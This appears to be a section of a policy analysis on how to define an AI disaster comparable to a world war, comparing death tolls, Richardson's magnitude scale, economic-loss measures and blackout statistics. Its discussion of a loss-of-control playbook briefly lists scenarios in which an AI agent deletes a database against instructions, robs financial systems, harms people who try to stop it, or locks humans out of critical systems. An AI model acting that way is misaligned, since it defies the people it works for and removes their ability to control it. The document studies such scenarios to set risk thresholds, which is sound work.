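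Counting excess deaths avoids having to attribute each death to a cause. If a country expects 500,000 deaths and records 650,000 in the year of a long blackout, the excess is 150,000, whatever causes the death certificates list. The method includes deaths that nobody connected with the disaster at the time, but it needs a reliable forecast of normal mortality and a death registry that keeps working even when hospitals fail. It also gives a net figure, so a fall in road deaths during the blackout would offset some of the deaths from cold and hunger.

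Deaths from an AI disaster and deaths from a war have to be counted by the same method. Comparing the excess deaths from a blackout with the battle deaths of the Second World War would make the blackout look four or five times worse, relative to the war, than it was.

### Why estimates for the world wars differ by millions

The First World War killed between 15 and 22 million people. Even estimates of military deaths, the best-documented part of the toll, differ by almost a million. In *War Losses* (1914-1918-online, 2014), the historian Antoine Prost compares three earlier estimates, which range from 9.2 to 9.5 million, with his own of 10.1 million.

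Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Sickness killed about 467,000 Ottoman soldiers, more than combat did, so leaving out disease cuts the Ottoman toll by more than half. One of the earlier estimates gives 325,000 Ottoman dead and the other two give 804,000. Prost includes French soldiers who died of influenza while serving, reasoning that life in the trenches had weakened them, but leaves out more than 38,000 American soldiers who died of illness before leaving the United States. Armies also listed men as "missing", a category that mixed the dead with prisoners and men in distant hospitals. French figures for the dead kept rising for months after the armistice, mainly because clerks were moving names from "missing" to "dead".

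The number of civilian deaths, roughly 6 to 13 million, is much less certain, because no office registered them as deaths from the war. The largest question is whether to count deaths from the influenza pandemic of 1918. Most estimates of civilian losses include some of its victims. Prost thinks they should not, since people in the warring countries would have caught the disease anyway, and it killed more than half a million people in the United States, far from the fighting. Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a survey of the worst disasters in history, uses estimates of 20 million deaths for the war and 41 million for the influenza. Including all the influenza deaths would triple the war's toll.

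For the Second World War, the Correlates of War data give 16.6 million battle deaths, the figure used by Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*. Broader estimates are several times higher:

| Deaths in the Second World War | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Military personnel, from all causes | 21 to 25.5 million |
| Civilians, from military action and crimes against humanity | 29 to 30.5 million |
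| Civilians, from war-related famine and disease | 19 to 28 million |
| Total, rounded | 70 to 85 million |

Some summaries give a lower total of 60 to 75 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from China, where estimates range from 14 to 20 million, and the Soviet Union, where they range from 20 to 27 million. The official Soviet figure was 20 million for many years, but the Russian government now uses 26.6 million, based on a 1993 study by the Russian Academy of Sciences. In countries that suffered this badly, historians often have only an estimate of the total population loss and a rough idea of how people died.

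Famine accounts for much of the rest. India lost about 87,000 soldiers, while two to three million civilians starved, mostly in Bengal. Famine killed another 2.4 to 4 million people in the Dutch East Indies. Many older compilations leave these deaths out, and a count of battle deaths alone would make India's losses look smaller than Yugoslavia's. The totals exclude births that the war prevented, but a fall in births would count towards the Metaculus threshold.

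Sarkees notes that governments may understate their own losses to avoid blame, or exaggerate them to win sympathy abroad. A government or company whose AI system had caused a disaster would also have a motive to understate the deaths to avoid blame, and might control some of the records.

The low and high totals for the Second World War differ by 15 million deaths, which is more than the ten million that Bostrom and Cirkovic gave as an example of a global catastrophe. The phrase "as deadly as the Second World War" is therefore too imprecise to serve as a definition by itself. The definition also needs a specific figure and a description of which deaths that figure includes.

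### Whether to count serious injuries

The California and New York laws count serious injuries as well as deaths, and OpenAI counts grave injuries. This makes sense for small thresholds, because after an accident with 50 victims, investigators can go through the hospital records and decide whether each injury qualifies.

The First World War suggests that counting the injured would work badly in a disaster with millions of victims. Armies recorded about 20 million wounded, but their medical services counted admissions, not individual people. A man who moved between three hospitals could be counted three times, and one with a light wound who went straight back to his unit might not be counted at all. Prost shows how much the result depends on guesswork. The French army recorded 4,194,000 evacuations of wounded men. Officials assumed that half of the wounded had been hit twice, so they divided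 by 1.5 and got 2.8 million men. Prost's own research in veterans' archives found that only 17.5% of the wounded in one region had more than one wound. Dividing by 1.175 instead gives 3.6 million.

The word "wounded" covered everything from an infected fingertip to the loss of both legs. About 1.1 million French veterans received a war pension, and roughly 100,000 of them had lost a limb, gone blind or been severely injured by gas. British doctors accepted shell shock as an injury, while French and German doctors often took it for cowardice.

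A second problem is that the ratio of injuries to deaths depends on the type of disaster. When historical sources give only total casualties, meaning killed plus wounded, the Correlates of War researchers assume three wounded for every death. At that ratio, a war could meet a threshold of ten million dead or injured with 2.5 million deaths. If a virus put 20 people in hospital for each one it killed, a pandemic could meet the same threshold with fewer than half a million deaths, provided that severe illness counts as an injury, which the wording leaves unclear.

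The Center for Systemic Peace instead judges harm as a whole, rating episodes of political violence from one to ten by their full impact on the societies that experience them. Such a rating can take account of injuries and trauma, but two people may rate the same war differently, and there is no simple way to tell who is right. For a threshold at world-war scale, it seems better to count only deaths and report injuries separately, preferably only permanent disabilities. The drawback is that the definition would need another criterion to include a disaster that blinded 100 million people and killed none.

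### Richardson's magnitude

Death tolls this uncertain call for a scale that tolerates large errors. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who had driven ambulances in the First World War, devised one while compiling a list of conflicts between about 1820 and 1950. As Brian Hayes explains in American Scientist's *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (2002), Richardson borrowed the idea from astronomers, who rank stars by magnitude. The magnitude of a conflict is the base-10 logarithm of the number of deaths:

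magnitude = log₁₀(deaths)

Each one-point increase in magnitude means ten times as many deaths. A murder with one victim has magnitude 0, a massacre of 100 people has magnitude 2, and a war with a million deaths has magnitude 6.

| Event or threshold | Deaths | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the California and New York laws | 50 | 1.7 |
| Usual line for a war | 1,000 in a year | 3.0 |
| All organised violence in 2025 | 244,600 | 5.4 |
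| Threshold in the survey by Saeri and colleagues | 1 million | 6.0 |
| Bostrom and Cirkovic's example | 10 million | 7.0 |
| First World War | 15 to 22 million | 7.2 to 7.3 |
| Second World War | 70 to 85 million | 7.8 to 7.9 |
| 10% of today's population | About 830 million | 8.9 |
| Everyone alive today | About 8.3 billion | 9.9 |

The Second World War killed more than a million times as many people as the laws' threshold requires, which puts the war about six steps above that threshold. The 10% threshold is one step above the war.

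Richardson thought that historians could usually estimate a conflict's magnitude to within half a step, even when they disagreed about the number of deaths. A war of magnitude 6, give or take 0.5, may have killed anywhere from 316,000 to 3.2 million people. This tolerance makes the scale useful for sorting disasters into broad classes, including in the first weeks, when reports would be unreliable. The scale is less useful near a threshold, where a small difference in magnitude can mean a large difference in deaths. A magnitude of 7.6 means 40 million deaths, and 7.9 means nearly 80 million.

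Anyone using the scale still has to decide which deaths count. Richardson left out deaths from famine and disease because he thought their causes were too hard to disentangle. He counted about 36 million deaths in the two world wars together and placed both wars at magnitude 7. With famine and disease included, the Second World War rounds up to magnitude 8. The difference is even larger for the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, which Richardson placed at magnitude 6, among wars with no more than about two million deaths. Many of its victims died of hunger and disease, and estimates that include them commonly reach 20 million or more.

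### Why there is no typical size of war

Richardson's list also shows how unusual the world wars were. They caused about 60% of the deaths in his records, which covered 130 years and included murders as well as wars. The smallest events, killings with one to three victims, came second with 9.7 million deaths. Everything in between, including more than 300 other wars, added up to less than a quarter of the total.

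War sizes have a heavy tail, which means that most wars are small but very large ones occur far more often than they would if sizes clustered around an average, as human heights do. Richardson proposed that war sizes follow a power law, in which the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^−α. A smaller exponent α makes very large wars more common.

Clauset tested whether war sizes follow a power law, using battle deaths in 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. For wars with at least 7,061 deaths, the best estimate of the exponent α was 1.53. The share of wars above a given size is then proportional to that size raised to the power of −0.53, so raising the threshold tenfold reduces the number of wars above it by a factor of only about 3.4. To illustrate how unusual such a distribution is, Clauset imagines that Americans' heights follow a power law with the real average.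 About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

The average death toll is a poor summary of wars because, as *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) points out, the deadliest wars dominate it. With an exponent below 2, the power law has no finite average, so the average of the recorded wars can jump whenever an exceptionally deadly war is added. Three-quarters of the wars in Clauset's data had fewer than 26,625 battle deaths, while the Second World War had more than 600 times that number.

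"A world war" is therefore not a standard size of war in the way that "a adult's height" is a standard length.

"The scale of a world war" refers to two wars at the far end of the distribution of war deaths, and the Second World War killed roughly four times as many people as the First. The gap in Richardson's list between about two million deaths and the world wars is a weak basis for a threshold, because so few wars are this large that such gaps can easily appear by chance.

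The data also contain no evidence that the Second World War is the upper limit on the size of wars. Clauset calculates that if the pattern has stayed the same since 1823, a war with at least as many battle deaths should occur about once every 161 years on average. Researchers disagree about whether it has. Only five large wars began between 1940 and 2003, compared with ten between 1914 and 1939. But Clauset finds that such a lull is quite likely to occur by chance and would have to last about another century to prove that the pattern had changed. Statisticians at the University of Oslo reached partly different conclusions from the same data. Other heavy-tailed curves also fit the record, and they give different odds for wars larger than any so far.

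Death tolls from single attacks have a much thinner tail than those from whole wars. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) reports exponents of about 2.5 for the events within a war, compared with 1.5 to 1.7 for entire wars. With an exponent of 2.5, events at least ten times as deadly are about 32 times as rare. Past wars became enormous mostly because many battles, bombings and massacres added up. An engineered pandemic could kill as many people after a single release, so the statistics of past wars are a weak guide to how large an AI disaster might be.

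### Converting the toll to today's population

The Second World War killed 70 to 85 million people, or 3.0% to 3.7% of the about 2.3 billion alive when it began. The same share of today's 8.3 billion people would be roughly 250 to 300 million. Anyone defining an AI disaster on the scale of that war therefore has to choose whether to match the number of people killed or the share of humanity killed. They could also compare average deaths per year, using the war's six-year length.

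| Basis of comparison | Second World War | Deaths needed to match it today |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 70 to 85 million deaths | 70 to 85 million |
| Proportional | 3.0% to 3.7% of people alive | 250 to 300 million |
| Absolute, per year | 12 to 14 million deaths a year | 12 to 14 million in a year |
| Proportional, per year | 0.5% to 0.6% of people a year | 40 to 50 million in a year |

The absolute number of deaths is the simplest measure, and it gives every death the same weight whenever it happens. A proportional threshold gives each death less weight as the population grows. A war that killed 70 million people today would kill 0.8% of humanity, a smaller share than the First World War did, but it would be odd to call it the lesser war. An absolute threshold also stays fixed, which suits a law or a company policy.

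The share of the population killed is a better guide than the number of deaths to how well the survivors could cope, because a larger share leaves fewer people to grow food, run hospitals and rebuild. Shares also allow comparisons across centuries. Steinhardt estimates that the An Lushan Rebellion in eighth-century China killed 13 million people, which is less than a fifth of the toll of the Second World War but 4.6% of the world's population at the time. He warns that many historical figures rest on guesswork, and this is especially true of figures this old.

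Clauset objects to dividing war deaths by world population when looking for trends. Doing so assumes that everyone contributes equally to violence, which would imply that doubling Canada's population makes a war in Yemen deadlier. It also nearly always makes war appear to decline, because the population has grown so fast. This objection is about what causes wars, so it applies less to measuring how badly a disaster damaged humanity.

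The share of the world's population killed can still obscure how severely individual countries were affected. The Second World War killed about 17% of the population in Poland, 0.9% in Britain and 0.3% in the United States. An AI disaster that killed a tenth of the people in a country of 100 million would be a national catastrophe comparable with the worst of that war, yet it would kill only 0.12% of humanity.

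Yearly death rates show how intense a disaster is and make it easier to compare short disasters with long ones, but they cannot replace total deaths. About 60 million people now die each year from all causes, so a proportional repeat of the Second World War would raise the world's death rate by two-thirds or more for six years. A pandemic that killed 14 million people in one year and then ended would match the war's actual yearly toll but kill fewer people than the First World War. A slower disaster that killed five million people a year for 20 years would kill 100 million without ever reaching that rate. How long a single disaster may last must be decided separately, when setting the event's boundaries.

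A repeat of the Second World War would fall well short of the 10% threshold that many forecasters use for a global catastrophe, whether it killed the same number of people or the same share of the world's population. The same number would be about 1% of people alive today, and the same share would be about a third of the threshold. No war on Steinhardt's list of the worst disasters reached 10%. Only two epidemics did: the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century, at 15%, and the Black Death, at 27%.

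The threshold of one million deaths in the survey by Saeri and colleagues falls even further short of a world war. It is less than a fiftieth of the toll of the Second World War, and on Richardson's scale it is in the same class as the Spanish and American civil wars. Ten million deaths is closer, at about half the toll of the First World War and roughly an eighth of the Second's.

A threshold of 1% of the people alive would fit the world wars better than any of these. The Second World War passed it easily, and the First passed it on Steinhardt's estimate of 20 million deaths but not on the lowest estimates. Today the threshold would be about 83 million deaths, close to the highest estimates for the Second World War, although the proportion of people killed would be about the same as in the First.

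## Measuring economic loss

An event can meet several of the thresholds in use today without killing anyone, as long as it costs enough. But the sums in those thresholds are hard to compare, because "economic damage" can refer to four different quantities:

- Property destroyed is the cost of replacing buildings, machines, power lines and other physical assets.
- Output lost is the gap between what an economy produced and its baseline, meaning what it would have produced without the disaster.
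- A fall in market value is a drop in the price at which investors trade shares or other assets.
- Wealth transferred is money that one party loses and another gains, as in a theft.

Only destroyed property and lost output make the world as a whole poorer. A thief who steals $5 billion leaves the victim $5 billion worse off, but somebody can still spend the money. Much of what the trading firm Knight Capital lost presumably went to the traders on the other side of its orders.

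Adding the four quantities together exaggerates the loss. A factory is worth roughly what its owners expect it to earn, so adding the price of a bombed factory to the value of the goods it would have made counts much of the same loss twice. Including the fall in the owner's share price would count it a third time. For a disaster on the scale of a world war, lost output is the most useful of the four because it includes losses that involve no physical damage, such as those from a pandemic that closes most of a country's factories.

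### The DeepSeek sell-off

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek revealed an AI model that performed about as well as leading American ones and had apparently cost far less to develop. Investors sold shares in companies that made chips, ran data centres or supplied electricity for AI. On 27 January US stocks lost roughly $1 trillion in market value, according to Semafor's *US tech stocks tumble following launch of China’s DeepSeek* (2025). The chipmaker Nvidia accounted for $589 billion of that, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company.

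An AI release set off a stock sell-off with losses ten times the $100 billion threshold in the survey by Saeri and colleagues. Yet the sell-off destroyed no property, and investors were reacting to news that a useful technology might have become cheaper. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, recovered its losses within days (Sherwood News). Nvidia's shares were back above their price before the sell-off about three weeks later (Advisor Perspectives, 2025), and after a year they had risen 58% from their price just after it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

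A trillion dollars can vanish and return like this because market value is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares. When even a small fraction of the shares sells at a lower price, all of them lose value on paper.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Hurricane Maria did $90 billion of damage to Puerto Rico in 2017, equal to 87% of the island's output that year. Parts of the island had no electricity for months. A threshold of $100 billion that does not specify the kind of loss would count the sell-off but not the hurricane.

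Share prices can also fall for good reason and stay down without any loss to the world. Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026) reports that software companies lost about $830 billion in market value over six trading days in early 2026. Reuters linked that week's fall to a plug-in that let Anthropic's Claude agent handle legal, sales, marketing and data-analysis work. Axios' *The AI disruption in software is here* (2026) describes how the selling began with companies such as Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom and then spread across the sector. If the investors were right, much of the lost value was an expected transfer, with profits moving from software companies to AI companies and customers paying less for the same work.

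A forecasting question on Manifold about an AI disaster costing $1 billion counts only direct damage and excludes a fall in share value caused by a damaged reputation. Another forecasting question, on whether an AI disaster will kill a million people or do $1 trillion of damage before 2070, has no explicit exclusion of that kind. A literal reader could argue that the fall in share value over DeepSeek already meets the $1 trillion threshold, though the person who wrote the question almost certainly had something worse in mind.

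Market prices are a useful early signal because they react within minutes, while output statistics take months. A crash can also harm the economy if banks stop lending and companies close. That harm would appear in lost output, so a definition that measures lost output can cover it without including market value.

### What the world wars cost

The best comparative figures come from research on rare economic disasters. Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, assembled yearly data on output per head for 36 countries and consumer spending per head for 24. They found 152 inflation-adjusted falls of at least 10% from peak to trough in output, and 95 in consumer spending. On average, these falls were 21 to 22% and lasted about three and a half years.

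The Second World War caused the most severe falls in their data:

| Fall per head | Output, First World War | Consumption, First World War | Output, Second World War | Consumption, Second World War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 36% | 42% | 74% | 41% |
| France | 29% | 22% | 41% | 58% |
| Netherlands | 26% | 44% | 52% | 54% |
| Japan | Under 10% | Under 10% | 50% | 64% |
| Britain | Under 10% | 17% | Under 10% | 17% |
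| United States | Under 10% | Under 10% | Under 10% | Under 10% |
| Average of all falls of 10% or more | 21% | 24% | 36% | 34% |

The averages leave out every country whose output or consumption held up, so they do not describe the world as a whole. A 36% fall in world output would be a far greater economic loss than the Second World War caused, because American output grew strongly during the war.

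The data also omit some of the worst losses, including those of the Soviet Union, China and Poland, where tens of millions of people died. Barro and Ursúa left out Malaysia and Singapore because nobody had figures for the occupation years, and they warn that data tend to be missing for the worst crises. An AI disaster that disabled statistical offices would cause the same problem.

For a disaster that involves a war, consumption is a better measure of loss than output. In both world wars, Britain's output rose while its people consumed 17% less, mostly because the country was making more weapons. A threshold based on output would miss Britain's loss in the Second World War. It would also show a loss for the United States in 1947, when output per head was 16% below its peak, probably because the country had stopped producing for the war, even though American consumption did not fall.

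Property damage can also be a misleading measure of economic loss. A common estimate is that bombing and ground fighting destroyed less than a fifth of Germany's industrial plant, but by 1946 output per head had fallen by almost three-quarters. Many surviving factories had no coal, transport or workers. An attack on computer networks could produce an even wider gap, stopping much of the economy while destroying almost no property.

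The influenza pandemic, which began before the First World War ended, also complicates the figures for that war. Barro, Ursúa and Weng (2020), in *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic*, used yearly counts of war deaths and influenza deaths to separate the two effects, and found that influenza also reduced output and consumption. The pandemic therefore caused some of the fall usually attributed to the war.

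Barro and Ursúa judged that the Great Depression of the early 1930s and the First World War had similar overall effects on output and consumption. A definition that accepts economic loss in place of deaths would therefore count a repeat of the Depression as a disaster on the scale of the First World War. Anyone who rejects that result would need to require a minimum number of deaths as well.

Estimates for a future war between great powers are much rougher. Stix and colleagues cite two estimates of the loss from a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan, one of 1% of world output (about $1 trillion) and one of 10% (about $10 trillion). Both cover only disrupted trade, not the direct costs of the fighting. Even the higher estimate is probably too low for a war that did serious damage to Chinese or American cities.

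### Adding up lost output over several years

The fall from peak to trough measures how deep a disaster goes but not how long it lasts. Cumulative output loss covers both. It is the sum, over a chosen number of years, of the gap between the baseline and actual output:

cumulative loss = Σ (baseline output in year t − actual output in year t)

World output in 2025 was about $111 trillion, according to World Bank data. Suppose a war hits countries that produce half of it, and their output falls to 36% below the baseline at the worst point, which matches the average fall in the Second World War. If output elsewhere stays at the baseline, world output is then 18% below it. The example assumes that output falls for three years and recovers over the next three, and it keeps the baseline at $111 trillion for simplicity.

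| Year | Shortfall in world output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | $7 trillion |
| 2 | 12% | $13 trillion |
| 3 | 18% | $20 trillion |
| 4 | 12% | $13 trillion |
| 5 | 6% | $7 trillion |
| Total | 54% of one year's output | $60 trillion |

This war costs six times the $10 trillion in Bostrom and Cirkovic's example and 600 times the threshold in the survey by Saeri and colleagues. Counting only the first year would give a loss of $7 trillion, less than Bostrom and Cirkovic's figure. The slow part of the recovery can cost more than the war itself. If output stayed 6% below the baseline for another 15 years, the extra loss would be $100 trillion.

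Losses that last for decades may be normal after an economic disaster. *Recovery from economic disasters* covers 180 disasters in 38 countries over two centuries, and a second set of 204 disasters since the Second World War. On average, the loss of output rose above 26% in the first few years, stayed above 20% for as long as 20 years, and took more than 50 years to disappear. If the whole world lost 26% of its output for three years and then 20% for 17 years, the total loss would be about 4.2 years of world output, or $465 trillion.

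That sum depends heavily on the baseline, since nobody can observe how a country would have grown for decades without its disaster. The usual shortcut is to extend the earlier trend. Barro and Ursúa found that this fits hardly any country except the United States, whose output after 1950 lies on its pre-1914 trend. The error in a 50-year estimate could easily exceed the loss in the first five years, so a shorter window is more reliable even though it misses some real harm.

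AI makes it harder to choose a baseline for measuring losses. Suppose forecasters expect AI to raise world output by 30% in a decade, but an accident leads governments to restrict it, and output rises by only 15%. The accident has cost trillions of dollars relative to the forecast, but people are still richer than before. A threshold for losses comparable to a war's should use a baseline that does not depend on optimistic forecasts, such as the average growth of the previous ten years.

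The measure should also use total output, not only output per head. If a pandemic killed 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people, and output fell by 8%, output per head would rise by about 2%. The disaster could appear as a small gain in Barro and Ursúa's series, which uses output per head.

A share of world output is a better threshold than a fixed sum in dollars. When Bostrom and Cirkovic published their example in 2008, $10 trillion was roughly a sixth of a year's world output; it is now about 9%. For a world war, a reasonable threshold would be a cumulative loss over five years equal to half of one year's output, about $56 trillion today. The war in the example would just pass this threshold. A repeat of Hurricane Maria would fall far short, as would the higher of the two Taiwan estimates unless the disruption lasted for years.

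### Pricing the loss of control

*The Loss of Control Playbook* is the most detailed attempt to rank AI disasters by their cost. Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research wanted to give policymakers a usable definition of loss of control. They reviewed 130 publications and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems. Only 12 included enough detail about the outcome to estimate a cost.

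They wanted to place each scenario on two axes. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They used economic impact as a proxy for both, reasoning that worse disasters and longer ones cost more. The costs vary so widely that they converted them to a logarithmic score, on which $1 scores 0 and $550 trillion scores 100:

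score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

They then divided the scale into three classes. "Deviation" covers minor harm that people can easily contain, such as an AI agent that deletes a company's database against instructions. "Bounded loss of control" covers great damage that people can eventually contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict loss of control" is permanent and total, as in human extinction.

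The line between Deviation and Bounded comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which the US Department of Homeland Security led in 2011 to identify the gravest threats to the country. The assessment treated a hurricane or a cyberattack on physical infrastructure as a national-level event if it caused more than $100 million in direct losses. For a cyberattack on data, the threshold was $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted the $1 billion threshold for inflation to about $1.4 billion, which gives a score of 62.

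| Scenario | Estimated cost | Score | What the estimate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system hacks into financial systems | $3 billion | 64 | Money stolen |
| AI email assistant makes people anxious | $6.3 billion a year | 66 | Treatment for 2.7 million more Americans |
| Rolling blackouts in the US and EU | $2.3 trillion | 84 | Electricity not delivered for three months |
| Conflict between the US and China | $5.5 trillion | 86 | Disrupted trade |
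| AI locks people out of critical systems | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Hurricane damage, scaled up to the whole US |
| Engineered pandemic causes chaos | $14.4 trillion | 89 | Cost of Covid-19 |
| Decades of economic dislocation | $16.7 trillion | 90 | Fall in world output in the Great Depression |
| Engineered pandemic with very high mortality | $120 trillion | 96 | 2 to 2.8 billion deaths |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Lives lost, averaged with world wealth |

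The threshold of $1.4 billion matches its score of 62, but some other dollar figures contain errors. A note gives the range of costs as $30 billion to $550 trillion, although the cheapest scenario in the appendix costs $3 billion. The low estimate for the blackouts is printed as $0.82 billion, but the calculation gives $0.82 trillion. The average of $2.3 trillion uses the correct figure, so neither error changes the classes.

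A more serious problem is that Stix and colleagues used each scenario's dollar estimate for both axes, so all 12 points lie on a diagonal line and the second axis adds no information. They acknowledge that severity and persistence can differ, but consider them close to equivalent for these scenarios.

Stix and colleagues' method gives a slump the same cost whether it lasts one year or 20, although persistence is half of what the cost is supposed to measure. The scenario describes "decades of economic dislocation", but they apply the 15% fall in world output between 1929 and 1932 to one year of today's output. They call the result extremely conservative. If output stayed 15% below the baseline for 20 years, the loss would be $334 trillion, 20 times their figure.

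The estimates also mix different types of loss. The $3 billion in the hacking scenario is a transfer, the blackout figure is the value of undelivered electricity, the hurricane figures are mainly damage, and the extinction figure includes the world's total wealth. By these estimates, the scenario with anxious email users is a worse disaster than the one in which an AI system robs banks and empties the accounts of anyone who tries to stop it. The treatment costs would even add to measured output, which includes health care. And if a fall in market value counted as economic impact, the DeepSeek sell-off would score 81, just below three months of blackouts across two continents.

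Some costs are too uncertain to support a ranking. Stix and colleagues estimated the cost of the lockout from critical systems by imagining first Hurricane Sandy and then Hurricane Maria striking the entire United States, which gave $1.3 trillion and $25.4 trillion. They averaged these to get $13.3 trillion, above the estimate for the war with China. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is $5.7 trillion, which would make the two scenarios almost equal in cost.

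Money measures severity worst at the top of the scale. Human extinction would count as a loss of $543.5 trillion, while 20 years of the average losses in *Recovery from economic disasters*, applied to the whole world, would total $465 trillion. The two would score within one point of each other, even though most people could survive the second. Stix and colleagues concede that economic impact may not be the perfect proxy, and suggest measures of health or wellbeing as alternatives.

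The Bounded class is too wide for judging whether a disaster resembles a world war. Its upper limit is nearly 400,000 times its lower limit, so it would include both a large bank robbery and a war that killed 80 million people. But the distinction between severity and persistence is worth keeping. A chart could show both in terms of economic output, with one axis for the loss in the worst year and the other for the number of years until output returned to the baseline. This would separate a short financial panic from a slump lasting a generation.

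### Falling wages in a growing economy

AI could also make many people poorer while total output rises, and measures of total output would not show this loss. Suppose automation raises a country's output by 10%, but the share that goes to workers falls from 60% to 40%. For every $100 the country produced before the change, workers received $60. It now produces $110, of which they receive $44, about 27% less than before.

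Standard data on economic disasters would not show this either. Barro and Ursúa note that per-person figures ignore how income and spending are distributed within a country. Average consumption could rise because the owners of AI companies were spending more, even if most households had to cut back. Wartime Britain is a partial precedent, since civilians consumed less while output grew, but there the armed forces used the goods that civilians gave up. With automation, owners would gain what workers lost, so in terms of the four quantities most of the loss would be a transfer.

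The case for excluding transfers is that almost every important technology takes income from somebody. Tractors put farm labourers out of work, and cheaper software hurts software companies. A definition that counted losses but ignored gains would class ordinary economic progress as a catastrophe once the economy was large enough. A government can also offset lost income, unlike deaths, by taxing the winners and supporting the losers.

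Subtracting the gains from the losses gives an equally strange result. If a thousand people became $10 trillion richer and a billion people became $9 trillion poorer, the net result would be a gain of $1 trillion. The billion people would each have lost $9,000 on average, which for many of them would be more than a year's income. It seems wrong for a definition of disaster to exclude this case because the gains were larger.

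Consumption among the poorer half of the population would be a better measure for this case than total output or jobs lost. It would capture mass impoverishment during a boom and the shortages of a war economy, but not a wave of layoffs in which people found other work or received enough support to live much as before. A fall of about a quarter would match the average fall in countries hit hard by the First World War, although that average covers whole populations. The fall should also have to last several years, so that a government has time to reverse it before it counts as a disaster on the scale of a world war.

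## Measuring loss of infrastructure

A blackout can affect almost everyone in a country but kill few people and cause little economic loss, so a definition based only on deaths and money would class it as a minor event. In February 2025, a fault shut down Chile's main north-south power line, and about 98% of the population lost electricity. The International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2026* (2026) puts the economic loss at $450 million, less than 0.5% of the $100 billion threshold in the survey by Saeri and colleagues.

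Engineers and governments use four other measures:

- Person-hours without service are the number of people who lose a service multiplied by the hours they go without it.
- The share of capacity lost is the fraction of a system's normal supply that stops.
- The time to restore is how long the service takes to return.
- The number of dependent systems is a count of the other services that fail as a result, such as water, hospitals and railways.

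The share of service lost is quick to measure but soon reaches its maximum. Spain and Portugal both lost 100% of their national load on 28 April 2025, and Spain restored it within 16 hours and Portugal within 12, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. European grid operators gave the blackout the highest rating on their incident scale, so even a year-long blackout could not be rated higher.

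Counting the people affected requires a baseline, just as counting lost output does. Statement's *Cuba Hit by Nationwide Power Grid Collapse* (2026) reports that about ten million people had no power when Cuba's national grid collapsed in July 2026, but that nearly two-thirds of the country had lost it before the collapse. Most of Nigeria's more than 200 million people face daily power shortages even when the grid works (BusinessDay).

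A single restoration time can mislead because the last repairs often take far longer than the rest. Britain's electricity restoration standard therefore has two targets. From 31 December 2026, the grid operator, NESO, must be able to restore 60% of demand within 24 hours of a total shutdown and all of it within five days.

The number of systems that depend on a piece of infrastructure helps to explain why a small fault can do great harm. In March 2025 a fire at one London substation cut power to more than 70,000 customers. Building's *How government is seeking to reduce risk to critical national infrastructure* lists Heathrow Airport, a hospital, roads, railways and three data centres among the services disrupted. But the count depends on what qualifies as one system, and it gives a data centre the same weight as a hospital.

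### Turning a blackout into person-hours

Person-hours combine the size of an outage with its length. The blackout in Spain and Portugal affected about 55 million people for roughly ten hours:

55 million people × 10 hours = 550 million person-hours

This figure is approximate because power returned at different times. Parts of northern Spain had electricity again by about 17:00, less than five hours after the failure, but other areas had none until the next morning. An exact figure would be the sum of the number of people without power in each hour.

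Hurricane Maria affected far fewer people than the Iberian blackout, but for far longer. Rhodium Group's *The World's Second Largest Blackout* (2018) estimates that Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands lost 3.4 billion customer-hours of electricity in the six months after the storm. Each customer is a household, so at three people per household the loss was about 10 billion person-hours. That is 18 times the Iberian total, in a population about one-sixteenth the size.

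Confusing households with people can change how blackouts rank. doc.surf's *List of major power outages*, a copy of a Wikipedia page, gives 4.8 billion "customer-hours" for blackouts in the Indonesian province of Aceh in November and December 2025, which would rank them above Hurricane Maria. The list also gives the number of people who lost power as 5.6 million. The total works out at 36 days for each of them, so it almost certainly counts people. Measured in person-hours, Aceh's loss was about half of Puerto Rico's.

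Person-hours also give the first hour without power the same weight as the thousandth. If 230,000 people had no electricity for 100 days, the total would match the Iberian blackout's, but a hospital generator with two days of fuel would outlast the Iberian blackout and not the 100-day outage. A threshold in person-hours therefore needs a minimum duration.

### Outages so far, and the official scenarios

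Hackers attacked three Ukrainian power companies in December 2015 and cut off power to 225,000 customers, but the companies restored it within a few hours, according to eWeek's *Hackers infiltrated Ukrainian power grid months before cyber attack* (2016). The attack is famous because it showed that hacking could black out homes, but the outage was very small compared with ordinary blackouts.

The largest recent outages had more ordinary causes. Investigators traced the Iberian blackout to several factors, including poor voltage control (ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, 2026). Extreme heat brought down Iraq's grid in August 2025. A fuel shortage left about ten million Cubans without power for some 29 hours in March 2026 (Gonzales, Ito and Reguant's research on blackouts). By September, Cuba's grid had collapsed at least six times that year (CBS News' *Cuba's power grid collapses again, leaving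 millions without electricity*, 2026).

The British government's National Risk Register includes a total failure of the national grid in winter. In an earlier edition, the Cabinet Office's *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)* assumed that full restoration could take up to seven days, and that restoring some critical services could take several months if equipment was damaged. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) still rates such a failure as unlikely but catastrophic, and warns of a "domino effect" on water, communications and transport.

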